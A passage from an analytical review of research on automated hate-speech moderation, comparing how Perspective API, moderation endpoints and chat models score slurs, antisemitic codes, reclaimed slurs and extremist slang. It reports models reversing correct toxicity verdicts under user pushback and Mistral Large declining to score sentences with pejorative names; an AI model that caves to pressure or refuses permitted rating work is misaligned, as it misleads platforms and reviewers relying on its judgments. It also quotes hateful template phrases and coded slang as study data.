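More surprisingly, sentences with slurs had lower average toxicity scores than the same sentences with standard names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The N-word was an exception and nearly always scored higher than "Black" or "Black people". Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise the other slurs as names for groups of people. If so, it would treat "___ are disgusting" as a complaint about some unknown thing.

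The standard names may also raise scores by themselves. Hartmann and colleagues point out that in Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. If "Jews" raises the score of almost any sentence, a sentence with the standard name could outscore one with a slur even if Perspective recognized the slur.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't fill the same templates with a word unrelated to the groups, such as "dentists". If a slur scored about the same as "dentists", Perspective would probably be treating it like any other noun. The gap between "dentists" and "Jews" would show how much the standard name adds to the score.

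The averages for slurs also rest on very few words. The paper lists only two for each group, and scores varied widely between slurs. Mendelsohn and colleagues leave a closer study of slurs to later work.

### Code words in 89 German posts

Mihaljević and Steffen used real posts instead of templates, drawn from a collection of 3,642 German Telegram and Twitter posts written during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the replacement test, they took 89 posts that contained openly antisemitic content, endorsed it and used words for Jews. They replaced those words with "Zionist", "Globalist" or "satanist Freemason" (in German). In compound words, they replaced only the part meaning "Jew", so an insult that joined "Jew" to "pig" kept "pig".

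Mihaljević and Steffen also tried putting triple parentheses, an antisemitic symbol for supposed secret Jewish influence, around the original words, and adding a hashtag to the end of each post. The table shows how many of the 89 posts scored above 0.5. They first presented the paper in September 2022, so the scores are at least that old.

| Version of the post | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Identity attack |
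|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69 | 60 | 85 |
| "Zionist" | 59 | 50 | 84 |
| "Globalist" | 49 | 38 | 73 |
| "satanist Freemason" | 76 | 67 | 86 |
| Triple parentheses | 66 | 55 | 85 |
| "#Israel" added | 72 | 64 | 87 |
| "#Juden" ("#Jews") added | 73 | 67 | 87 |

When "Globalist" replaced the group name and the rest of each post stayed the same, the number of posts scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 69 to 49. A system that flagged posts above 0.5 would have lost 20 of its 69 detections. More than half of the 89 posts still scored above 0.5 without a word for Jews, so their surrounding text was hostile enough to pass that threshold on its own.

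"Satanist Freemason" had the opposite effect, raising the toxicity count to 76. Mihaljević and Steffen attribute this to the adjective, which is negative in itself. That seems likely, but the replacement adds an adjective as well as changing the noun. Testing "Freemason" alone would have shown whether the noun lowered scores as "Globalist" did.

Counting posts above a cut-off can misrepresent how much scores changed. Mihaljević and Steffen report that the replacements affected toxicity scores less than scores for the other two attributes. Yet replacing the group name with "Globalist" moved 20 posts below the cut-off for toxicity and only 12 for identity attack. This is probably because identity-attack scores started much higher, with a median of 0.83 for openly antisemitic posts in the collection, so they could fall a long way and still be above the 0.5 cut-off.

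The paper reports no human ratings of the altered posts, so we can't tell how much of the drop matches a milder reaction from readers.

### Adding a word for Jews

Mihaljević and Steffen also added "#Juden" to all 679 posts in their collection that expressed or discussed antisemitism. The share of posts scoring above 0.5 rose from 49% to 68% for toxicity and from 72% to 96% for identity attack. Adding "#Israel" raised the toxicity share only to 57%.

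The hashtag had much less effect on the 89 openly antisemitic posts, raising the toxicity count only from 69 to 73. Those posts already contained words for Jews, so the hashtag added little new information. Many of the 679 posts, by contrast, attacked a "financial elite" or similar targets without mentioning Jews.

On average, "#Juden" raised toxicity scores by 0.08 and identity-attack scores by 0.20, but it had almost no effect on posts longer than about 2,000 characters. One possible reason is that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Hartmann and colleagues describe in their review of the tool. If that limit applied here, Perspective never processed a hashtag at the end of a long post, and the averages understate the hashtag's effect on short posts.

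A higher score after adding "#Juden" ("Jews") can be correct, because the hashtag makes a post about bankers who secretly run the world more clearly antisemitic. To show that Perspective reacts to the word itself, we need to add the hashtag to harmless texts.

In a later study, Steffen and colleagues examined about 57,000 English, German and French comments from news sites and social media. They compared identity-attack scores for comments that contained words for Jews or Israel with scores for comments that did not.

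| Experts' label | Median score without such words | Median score with such words |
|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 | 0.64 |

A typical comment that mentioned Jews or Israel without being antisemitic scored higher than a typical antisemitic comment that mentioned neither. The comments also differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. For instance, people who mention Israel may be arguing angrily about a war. Still, the result was in the same direction in the hashtag experiment, where the rest of the text did not change.

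Steffen and colleagues also found that 75% of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.5 for toxicity. The comments came from a project that focused on mainstream political discussion, where people often express antisemitism through irony and allusion.

### Denying the Holocaust and stressing its gravity

Mihaljević and Steffen scored two short texts about the Holocaust from their collection. One denies that it happened, and the other calls it unique in its contempt for humanity and its consequences for the world.

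| Attribute | Denial | Statement of its gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Insult | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Identity attack | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Threat | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The threat scores are the hardest to defend, because the second sentence threatens nobody. "Holocaust" occurs in both sentences, so that word alone can't explain the difference. The second sentence adds "contempt for humanity" to describe the Nazis' crime, and Perspective seems to have scored the phrase as if the writer were expressing that contempt. The denial uses an ordinary "not" and contains no rude or violent words.

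The denial is offensive because of the writer's stance, meaning whether the writer endorses or condemns what the sentence is about. A reader who knows that the Holocaust happened sees at once that the first writer is insulting its victims. A network that has mainly learned which words and phrases occur in toxic comments is unlikely to detect the insult. The score of 0.13 is also too low by Perspective's own definition of toxicity, since Holocaust denial would surely drive many people out of a conversation.

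The two sentences differ in length and in nearly every word, so they are not a minimal pair. "The Holocaust happened" would be a closer match for the denial. If it also scored about 0.13, the "not" would have no effect on Perspective's score.

Mihaljević and Steffen found the same tendency across their collection. Posts that criticised antisemitism had higher median scores on every attribute except threat than posts that endorsed it. But stance was confounded with platform, since nearly 95% of the Telegram posts on the subject endorsed antisemitism, while more than 70% of the tweets criticised it. The researchers had also picked the tweets using keywords related to antisemitism, so the critical posts may have scored higher partly because they contained more words like "Nazi".

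Other moderation services have similar problems. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services, including Perspective, and found that they often relied on group names, missed implicit hate and wrongly flagged replies that opposed hate.

### Are Islamophobic posts more toxic than antisemitic ones?

Mustafa and colleagues used Perspective to compare 350 Islamophobic posts with 350 antisemitic ones. The Islamophobic posts had an average toxicity of 0.67 and the antisemitic posts 0.40. The researchers conclude that hate speech against Muslims is much more toxic than hate speech against Jews.

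The difference between the two samples is too large to be chance. A t-test gave t = 17.01, which with 350 posts in each group implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 within each group. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a random Islamophobic post would outscore a random antisemitic one about four times in five. But the test can't establish whether the difference comes from the group under attack or from how the researchers found the posts.

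The two sets of posts came from very different search terms. Mustafa and colleagues began with distorted names to find the Islamophobic posts, but took the antisemitic posts from an earlier project that had searched for coded terms. They note that a coded term like "control" can be harmless or antisemitic, but the terms for Muslims can't be used both ways.

The most common words in each sample reflect those searches. The Islamophobic posts are full of slurs about head coverings and skin colour, while "jewish", "zionist" and "world" are prominent in the antisemitic ones. "Zionist" was one of the words that lowered scores in the German experiment. One antisemitic post in the paper, which claims that globalists, "the cabal" and Zionists have declared war on America, scored 0.37.

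Two of the Islamophobic examples show how closely the scores follow rude language. A post that calls for burning every mosque in the country scored 0.65. Another, which uses a slur about skin colour twice and says the writer hates all of its targets and wants them out of the country, scored 0.90. Most people would presumably consider the call to burn mosques at least as serious.

Wording can produce a gap of this size even when the target stays the same. In Mihaljević and Steffen's collection, the median identity-attack score was 0.83 for openly antisemitic posts and 0.53 for coded ones. That difference of 0.30 is slightly larger than the 0.27 between Mustafa and colleagues' two averages. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different attributes and languages, but it makes wording a plausible explanation for most of the 0.27 gap.

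The two samples may also have been cleaned differently. In the printed antisemitic example, "as" has become "a" and "has" has become "ha", which is typical of software that reduces words to their dictionary forms. The Islamophobic examples still have their capitals, commas and normal grammar. If Perspective received the texts in that form, the cleaning could explain some of the difference in scores.

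Some evidence supports Mustafa and colleagues' argument. When they labelled the Islamophobic posts, they preferred those with fewer toxic words, yet the posts still averaged 0.67. Perspective's known errors could also have narrowed the gap. Most of the slurs in the template experiment scored lower than standard names, which suggests that Perspective may underrate posts full of slurs. It also tends to give higher scores to any text that mentions Jews, and "jewish" was among the most common words in the antisemitic sample.

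Open abuse is also harmful in itself. A Muslim who reads these forums will understand a slur immediately, while a Jewish reader might overlook a remark about "globalists". If people on 4chan do abuse Muslims more openly than Jews, a toxicity score is a reasonable way to measure that difference.

The data show that posts found by searching for anti-Muslim slurs are more openly abusive than posts found by searching for antisemitic codes, which is a narrower claim than the paper's. They don't show that Islamophobic posts in general are more toxic, because 4chan also has plenty of open antisemitic slurs, and a search for those might have produced an average just as high. The data also don't test the researchers' hypothesis that hate against Muslims is "more violent", because the study doesn't report Perspective's separate score for threats.

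A fairer comparison would use posts found by searching for slurs against both groups, or random posts that mention either group, with people picking out the hateful ones. Replacing every slur and code in the existing 700 posts with "Muslims" or "Jews" would be quicker. If the gap nearly disappeared, the names would account for most of it. The result would still depend on how much the words "Muslims" and "Jews" themselves affect Perspective's scores, so each post would need a third version with an unrelated group such as "dentists". Perspective could score the 1,400 new versions in under half an hour at one request per second, but only until December 31.

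## Slurs in friendly sentences, scored by seven moderation systems

The two replacement experiments changed the names in hateful texts and scored the results with one classifier, Perspective API. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, including friendly ones such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the friendly sentences near the top of the scale, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored them near the bottom. (An endpoint is a service that other software can use.)

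### Every name in every sentence

Each hateful sentence starts with "All" or "Some", followed by one of 125 group names and a phrase such as "are animals" or "are ruining our country". It can stop there or continue with one of 70 endings. Of these, 25 are mildly hostile, 25 call for harm outright, and 20 announce or urge a specific action, such as burning down a building. The researchers combined every option with every other (a factorial design), so every name appears in the same set of sentences.

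The paper gives 55 hateful phrases and 958,500 hateful sentences, but those figures don't fit together. Counting "no ending" as a 71st option, the total should be

2 × 125 × 55 × 71 = 976,250

With 54 phrases, there would be exactly 958,500 sentences, or 7,668 per name, which is also the number the paper reports. One phrase probably dropped out, which makes no difference to the results. Fasching and Lelkes added 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones, such as "Some [group] are okay".

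Two of the seven systems were moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and Mistral. Four were chat models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Perspective.

The chat models received a short prompt that began "Rate this text for hate speech". They had to answer T if the text needed flagging or F if it was safe, then give a number from 1 (no hate speech) to 10 (extreme), with 5 as moderate. The prompt included one sample answer, "F,1". Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left out a definition of hate speech so they could measure each model's own standard for it.

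### Average scores for the hateful sentences

On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences the highest average score, 0.943, followed by Mistral Large with 0.797. DeepSeek V3, Claude and OpenAI's endpoint averaged between 0.583 and 0.714, while GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Perspective averaged 0.514.

A higher average isn't necessarily better, partly because the systems measure different things. Mistral's endpoint returns its confidence that a text is hateful, while GPT-4o rated severity. The chat models' published spreads are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the ratings from 1–10 to 0–1. If so, GPT-4o's average corresponds to about 6.1 out of 10, a little above "moderate".

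The hateful set pairs every name with every phrase, so it also contains sentences that few people would call hate speech, such as "Some Nazis are violent" and "Some college students are too sensitive". The study has no human ratings to show what the averages should have been. The researchers are now comparing the systems' results with people's perceptions, according to *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication at their university.

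Comparing two names within one system avoids the problem of different scales. Claude's average was 0.642 for hateful sentences about Christians and 1.0 for the same sentences with the N-word. Perspective's averages were 0.588 and 0.810. These results fit the N-word's high scores in the earlier template experiment.

The systems agreed most about the worst slurs. Their average scores for the most severe anti-Black slur had a standard deviation of only 0.09, compared with more than 0.2 for 98 of the 125 names. For "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 (OpenAI's endpoint) to 0.943 (Mistral's).

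### What a slur adds to a compliment

The positive sentences say that a group's members are "awesome to be around" or "make the world a better place". When the sentences used ordinary names for the groups, most systems gave them an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

Some of the higher scores are defensible. Mistral's endpoint gave more than 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, and OpenAI's gave 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes discuss these scores under false positives, but "All KKK members make the world a better place" endorses a violent racist organisation, so OpenAI's score looks like the mistake.

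For slurs, the paper gives enough figures to compare Claude with OpenAI's endpoint in both kinds of sentence.

| System and type of sentence | Ordinary name | Racial slur |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, friendly | About 0.02 | 0.855 to 0.998 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hateful | 0.642 (Christians) | 1.0 (worst anti-Black slur) |
| OpenAI's endpoint, friendly | About 0.02 | 0.018 to 0.142 |
| OpenAI's endpoint, hateful | 0.814 (Christians) | At least 0.810 (worst anti-Black slur) |

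The last figure is a minimum because Perspective's 0.810 was the lowest of the seven averages for that slur.

For Claude, putting a racial slur into a friendly sentence raised the average score by more than 0.8, and making the sentence hateful could then add no more than 0.145. OpenAI's endpoint responded more to the hateful wording, which added at least 0.67, while the slur added about 0.12 at most. The GPT-4 study lacked this kind of comparison of slur and wording for "Mohammedan". The comparison is imperfect because "Christians" is not the ordinary name for the people the slur targets, but the difference between the two systems is far too large for that to explain.

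This may be partly because OpenAI trained the endpoint on filled-in templates, which exposed it to sentences where the hostility is in the predicate.

Fasching and Lelkes also average the scores for the friendly sentences across all seven systems. The average is 0.616 for the worst anti-Black slur, 0.526 for antisemitic slurs and 0.519 for homophobic ones. These averages combine scores near 1 from some systems with scores near 0 from others, so they don't mean that each system gave a moderate score.

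### Dated names and coded terms

The 125 names include "cripples" and "imbeciles", once ordinary words whose scores could have shown how the systems treat dated names. Fasching and Lelkes don't discuss either word separately. They give an average of 0.719 for the disability category, but its 13 names range from "blind people" to outright slurs.

The list contains "Muslims" but no outdated or distorted name for them, such as "Mohammedans". The closest comparison is "commies", a scornful short form of "communists". Friendly sentences containing it scored below 0.035 on average, so the systems don't give high scores to every disrespectful name. But they may give lower scores to names for political groups, so "Mohammedans" could score quite differently.

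Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that templates can't reproduce coded language, subtle cultural references or new slang. Adding "globalists" to the list would not have solved this, because "All globalists are a plague on society" is hostile no matter whom "globalists" refers to.

### Two policies for slurs

Fasching and Lelkes conclude that Mistral's endpoint and Claude treat a slur as harmful in any sentence, while less sensitive systems seem to score the sentence by its overall sentiment. There are good arguments for both approaches.

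A slur expresses contempt whatever the rest of the sentence says. People who admire a group rarely call it by a slur, so "All [slur] are great people" is more likely to be sarcasm or a provocation than a compliment. Members of the group still have to see the word. Flagging slurs in every sentence is also hard to evade, whereas allowing them in friendly sentences would let anyone post them freely by adding praise.

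Some evidence suggests that slurs can do harm even when the speaker means none. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes two experiments in which people listened to audio clips. In the first, conservatives who heard reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves) became less sensitive to ordinary hate speech, while the effect among liberals was not statistically significant. The second experiment confirmed the effect in 242 conservative heterosexual adults. Still, a platform that removed reclaimed slurs for this reason would restrict one group's speech because of how other people react to it.

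Some people have good reasons to write a slur, such as reporting abuse, which is the first argument for judging the whole sentence. Reacting to the word alone also makes scores less useful for setting priorities. Claude's average scores for some slurs were almost as high in compliments as in sentences that included calls for extermination, so a moderator who sorted posts by score could not be sure of seeing the calls for extermination first.

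Sentiment is a poor substitute for context. "They're all [slur], God bless them" sounds cheerful but may be meant cruelly. Friends who use a reclaimed slur may be complaining, boasting or teasing each other, so a system that checks for kind words will fail to detect that they are friends.

### Reclaimed slurs in real posts

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked members of the affected groups to judge real posts, 100 for each of three words: the N-word, the F-word (a slur for gay men) and the B-word (an insult for women). This paper is separate from the 2025 *IYKYK* study of extremist slang. Six to nine people judged each set. Among other questions, they said whether they would want software to report each post as hate speech, once assuming the writer belonged to the group and once assuming the writer did not.

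The researchers compared these answers with Perspective's identity-attack scores. For posts with the N-word, the score differed from the share of people who wanted the post reported by an average of 0.42 if the writer was Black and 0.14 if the writer was not. No post with the N-word scored below 0.40. Perspective therefore scored these posts as if nearly everyone who writes the N-word were not Black. It also misjudged innocent meanings, giving a high score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once that used the British slang word for them.

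*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), by two of the same researchers, tested whether nine systems could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones in these 300 posts. Agreement with the majority of the human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the N-word, the highest kappa was 0.04. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. GPT-4o was the only chat model to beat that accuracy, and only after the researchers added definitions to its prompt.

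Chance and Chang conclude that all the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed, but the human judgments are a weak standard for testing this. When the researchers counted both kinds of reclamation (pride and camaraderie) as one, agreement among the judges was 0.21 for the B-word, 0.10 for the F-word and −0.03 for the N-word. The systems' performance followed the same order. If six people agree no more than they would by answering at random, their majority vote is partly luck, and even an excellent model could not match it reliably.

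Some of the failures are too extreme for that explanation. WildGuard, an open moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. It was built to check requests to chatbots, which may be why it did so badly with ordinary posts.

OpenAI's endpoint also did worse than the friendly templates would suggest. It often gave high hate or harassment scores to posts that the judges considered reclaimed, and scores near zero to many derogatory uses of the B-word. Real reclaimed speech contains little of the plain praise in "All [slur] are great people", so low scores for the templates did not protect it. (Chance and Chang also report written explanations from this endpoint, which normally returns only flags and scores, so those results are hard to interpret.)

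Adding definitions moved GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 closer to the human majority and Meta's Llama 3 further from it. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model built on Gemma 2, the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this a uniform shift that did not improve the model's ability to tell the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts does separate them a little, but the fall for derogatory posts means the model would miss more genuine insults.

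Telling a model who is speaking could improve its results, but the evidence is mixed. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* reports that three language models had F1 scores of 0.39 or less on posts by members of the group, even when the prompt said that the author was a member. Adding worked explanations to the prompt improved their results.

Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, had more success with models that process both images and text. He varied the slurs and the users' apparent demographics in simulated social media posts, and compared the models' judgments with people's. The preprint, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that GPT-4o's decisions matched human norms about who may use a reclaimed slur. But a system that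 relies on such cues has to guess a user's race or sexuality from a profile, and anyone can use a false photograph.

### Flags and thresholds

A platform has to decide what to do with each post, so Fasching and Lelkes also studied the systems' flags. For each system except Perspective, which gives none, they estimated the score at which a flag became more likely than not. OpenAI's endpoint used a threshold of about 0.40 for every group, and Mistral's used 0.629. OpenAI's endpoint would therefore leave most friendly sentences with racial slurs unflagged, since their average scores were at most 0.142.

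The chat models' thresholds varied with the name, but were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large and lower for Claude and GPT-4o. For the worst anti-Black slur and one slur about sexual orientation, the estimated thresholds for Claude and GPT-4o were effectively zero. The researchers take this to mean that the two models flagged nearly everything containing those words, whatever the score.

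A threshold of zero fairly describes the flags, but it could be misleading. Claude's average score for hateful sentences with the worst anti-Black slur was 1.0, so it almost never gave one a low score. The data therefore can't show whether Claude would have flagged a sentence it rated 2 out of 10. The GPT-4o estimate has the same problem if its scores were also close to the maximum.

The prompt asked the chat models for T or F before the score, so they could not have made that decision by comparing the score with a threshold. The estimated thresholds describe how the flags and scores were related, and this might have been different if the prompt had asked for the score first.

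Mistral Large's threshold for anti-Black slurs was above 0.6, compared with about 0.4 for "Christians". Taken literally, this means a sentence with a slur had to show more evidence of hate to be flagged than one with "Christians". But Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with pejorative names, so the estimate comes only from the sentences it scored.

### Ten prompts and the same answers

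Fasching and Lelkes tested ten prompts on a sample of 1,000 potentially harmful sentences before choosing one. The prompts differed in length, scale, answer format and definition of hate speech, and each chat model answered every prompt ten times per sentence. Agreement within each model was high for both flags and scores (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), but different models disagreed substantially. The prompt's wording is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and the other chat models.

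This result also makes it less likely that a badly worded prompt caused GPT-4's swing on "Mohammedan", though the researchers tested GPT-4o rather than GPT-4, and a forum post is harder to judge than "All [group] are evil". It doesn't rule out an effect from instructions about slurs, because both policies for slurs give a hateful sentence a high score. To find out whether a prompt can switch a model from one policy to the other, the researchers would have had to vary the prompt on the friendly sentences.

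*Jagged Judges*, an August 2026 study from Meta, tested stability in nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the toxicity test, the researchers chose 100 contestable statements about demographic groups from ToxiGen, a public collection. They repeated the same prompt, added a random string of characters that the model was told to ignore, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. They avoided paraphrasing the prompts, on the grounds that a small change in a policy's wording can legitimately change the verdict.

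They then challenged each verdict for up to ten rounds. The table shows how often the toxicity verdicts changed, averaged over the nine models. On the five-point scale, only moves of two points or more counted as changes.

| Test | Toxic or not toxic | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Random string added | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Two arguments in reverse order | 2.8% | 0.9% |
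| "Are you sure?" | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| Three invented reviewers disagree | 25.1% | 19.3% |
| At least one of three chatbots argues the other side successfully | 68.6% | 62.4% |

The small changes in the first three rows are consistent with the high alpha from the ten prompts, especially since these statements were borderline. The much larger changes under pressure matter less for ordinary moderation, where nobody argues with the model. They could matter if a platform let users appeal to a chatbot, because a persistent user might get it to reverse a correct decision.

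Models from the same company could differ greatly. Averaged over all six kinds of pressure, the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 kept 92% of its toxic/not toxic verdicts, while the version without reasoning kept 57%. Yet across all the study's tasks, the reasoning version was the least stable of the nine models when tested without pressure, so a model's stability in those tests may not predict how well it keeps its verdicts under pressure.

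Across the five datasets with correct labels, 56% to 63% of the changes models made under scripted pressure were away from the right answer. The Meta researchers conclude that the models give in more than they accurately reassess. But a judge that starts out mostly right has more right answers to change than wrong ones. If it were right 75% of the time and reversed yes/no verdicts at random, 75% of the reversals would be mistakes. So although the models became less accurate, their changes may still have been somewhat better than chance.

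The toxicity policy in *Jagged Judges* was far more specific than Fasching and Lelkes' prompt. It counted both slurs and positive stereotypes as toxic, with an exception for quotations in analysis, so "All [slur] are great people" would violate it in two ways. A platform that wanted to allow reclaimed slurs would need a different rule, and the results for added definitions suggest that some models would apply it badly.

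Disagreement among the nine models before anyone challenged them was the best predictor that a verdict might change. For the toxicity statements, verdicts changed less often when the initial majority was larger, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.86. A platform could ask several models about each post and send the posts they disagree on to a human reviewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's endpoint would disagree on nearly every friendly sentence containing a racial slur, so the reviewer would still need a rule for slurs.

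## Newer models on extremist slang and antisemitic codes

A model's prompt can include a rule for slurs, a definition of hate speech, a note about the forum or a few sample posts. Adding this text is much cheaper than training a new model. In studies from 2025 and 2026, such additions greatly improved one model's definitions of extremist slang, but they had smaller and less predictable effects on whether models judged posts correctly. Some also caused more false alarms.

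### Labelling the words of two forums

*IYKYK* tested language models on vocabulary from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers collected 19.4 million posts and used statistics to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups then labelled the words.

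For each word, the experts saw ten posts and considered whether seeing the word in a neutral setting would make them suspect its user belonged to the group. Each expert agreed well with one of the paper's authors in a pilot of 50 words (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79), but only one expert labelled each full list. They accepted 1,401 incel words and 399 Stormfront words.

The labels concern group membership rather than hate. The instructions gave "clavicles" as an example of a word to accept, although it insults nobody. A model that matched every label would be good at guessing who was speaking but might still be poor at telling whether a post was hateful.

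Seven open models, most of them released in 2024, labelled the same words. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the highest F1 on both lists, 0.80 for the incel words and 0.64 for Stormfront's. These scores don't show that incel slang is easier to label, because far more of the incel candidates were genuine. Accepting every candidate would give an F1 of 0.63 on the incel list and 0.23 on Stormfront's, so Llama 3.3 improved more on that baseline with the Stormfront words. The incel list also contains 570 words built from a few recurring parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", that make them easy to recognise. Without those words, the best incel score was 0.71.

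The shortest prompt only defined in-group language. A longer one added the experts' instructions, the forum's name and its ideology, and raised F1 by about ten points for both forums. Adding sample posts did not reliably raise F1 further. With the posts, the models found more genuine in-group words but also accepted more ordinary ones, perhaps because the prompt presented the posts as coming from the forum, which linked every word in them to the group.

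### Working out what a word means

Sample posts helped much more when the task was to define a word. Llama 3.3 wrote the definitions and the experts graded them. The model defined 44.7% of the incel words correctly when the prompt gave only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when it included the full instructions and ten posts. For Stormfront, the model defined 73.5% correctly with ten posts, hardly more than with one.

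The researchers think the meanings of Stormfront's words are harder to infer because many are acronyms or symbols. "KLASP", for instance, stands for the Ku Klux Klan motto "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama 3.3 expanded it to "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". A reader can tell from the post that it is some kind of sign-off, but not what the letters stand for.

Sample posts can also mislead a model about words that have ordinary meanings. The test word "apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten sample posts were about actual helicopters. The same could easily happen with "globalist" or "Abdul", since a random sample would contain many innocent uses. To prevent this, someone would first have to pick out the coded uses, which is the task the model was meant to do.

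Some of the errors would matter a great deal to a moderator. In an incel post about a film, Llama 3.3 translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships and "going ER" as extreme distress or rage. "Roping" actually means suicide, and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, a reference to the killer Elliot Rodger.

The researchers also trained XLM-T, a smaller model already trained on social media text, on about nine million posts from each forum before fine-tuning it to classify extremist content. Its best score for rating how radical an English text was rose from 56.9 to 62.1 (F1 averaged over the categories). The version with the highest score had trained on incel posts, although the test texts were mostly jihadist or far-right, so it may have learned how angry forum users write rather than what particular codes mean.

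On ordinary hate speech, the gains were about one point. Stormfront posts helped with hate against immigrants, and incel posts with hate against women.

### A policy in the prompt

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, had eight open models released between July 2024 and March 2025 classify 11,315 tweets from conversations about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic under the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA). Many governments have adopted that definition, but critics object to some of its examples about Israel on free-speech grounds. A model's answer therefore counts as correct in this study if it matches the judgment of people applying a disputed definition.

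Most models did as well with the IHRA's two-sentence definition as without it, or slightly worse. Adding the IHRA's eleven examples helped most models but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B less accurate. Those two might have had more to gain from the text, since they were among the three models that did not mention the IHRA when the researchers asked them to define antisemitism.

A prompt with five steps worked better. The model had to break the post into parts, look for sarcasm, quotation or coded language, check whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it, compare the post with the policy, and judge the writer's stance. With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.66, the best in the study and 0.09 higher than with the policy alone.

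Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The steps on sarcasm, stance, and promoting versus warning mattered most. Removing the reminder to compare the post with the policy seems to have improved most models' scores, although the policy stayed in the prompt. The steps seem to have helped by asking what the writer was doing rather than by repeating the rules.

On an earlier version of the collection, with 6,941 tweets, even the best model had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.78, so about a third of its flags were wrong and it missed more than a fifth of the antisemitic tweets. It still did slightly better than a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained specifically for the task.

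### A joke about George Soros

All eight models wrongly flagged a tweet whose writer pretends to be shocked by another user's remark and adds, "Next you're gonna tell me that Soros doesn't control all Jews". The writer then pretends to find it just as hard to believe that devil-worshipping city dwellers don't subsidise country people. Conspiracy theorists often use the name of George Soros, a Jewish billionaire, as a code for Jewish power. The writer seems to be mocking people who believe such theories, and the annotators labelled the tweet not antisemitic.

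With the policy alone, Llama 3.1 70B's explanation was that the tweet implied Soros controls "all Jews", with no mention of sarcasm. With the guiding steps, its explanation identified "irony and hyperbole" but still concluded that the writer was using coded language to spread stereotypes. It did not account for the fact that, if the writer is joking, the writer is mocking the claim about Soros as absurd.

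A person might hesitate too. The tweet contains a homophobic slur, and it starts with the names of three other accounts, which suggests that it is a reply. The models received only the tweet's text, while the annotators could also look at replies, links and images. Any message it answered might have shown whom the writer was mocking.

A less excusable error involved a fan's tweet in which a one-letter typo had turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur. Using the guiding steps, Llama 3.1 70B wrote that the tweet did not directly target Jews but still labeled it antisemitic. It also wrote that the IHRA definition lists the word as an example of antisemitism, although the version in its prompt lists no slurs. The models made a similar mistake with the nickname of the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

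These tweets belong to a set of 260 that all eight models got wrong. Two of the researchers sorted the errors by type. Offensive tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of the errors, including most of the false alarms. Quotations and news reports accounted for 25%, including most of the misses. Opinions made up 21%, typos and irrelevant names 8%, and sarcasm 6%.

### Measuring the models' explanations

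Patel and colleagues also compared the models' written answers by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the distance between the lists from 0 (highly similar) to 1 (substantially different). Different models wrote similar answers when given only the policy, but their answers differed more when the guiding steps were added. The average distance between Mistral 8B and the other models rose from 0.11 to 0.38, while for Llama 3.1 70B it rose only from 0.11 to 0.17.

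The researchers then compared how much each model's answers varied. With the policy alone, seven of the eight models varied either more or less in their answers about flagged posts than in their answers about other posts. With the guiding steps, only three did. The researchers suggest that the greater uniformity may reduce hallucinations and bias. But five fixed steps would make any set of answers more alike, including wrong ones, and the method can't detect a false statement such as the one about the IHRA's list. The prompt did ask for the verdict last, so the explanations could have influenced the verdicts.

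### Reports of antisemitic incidents

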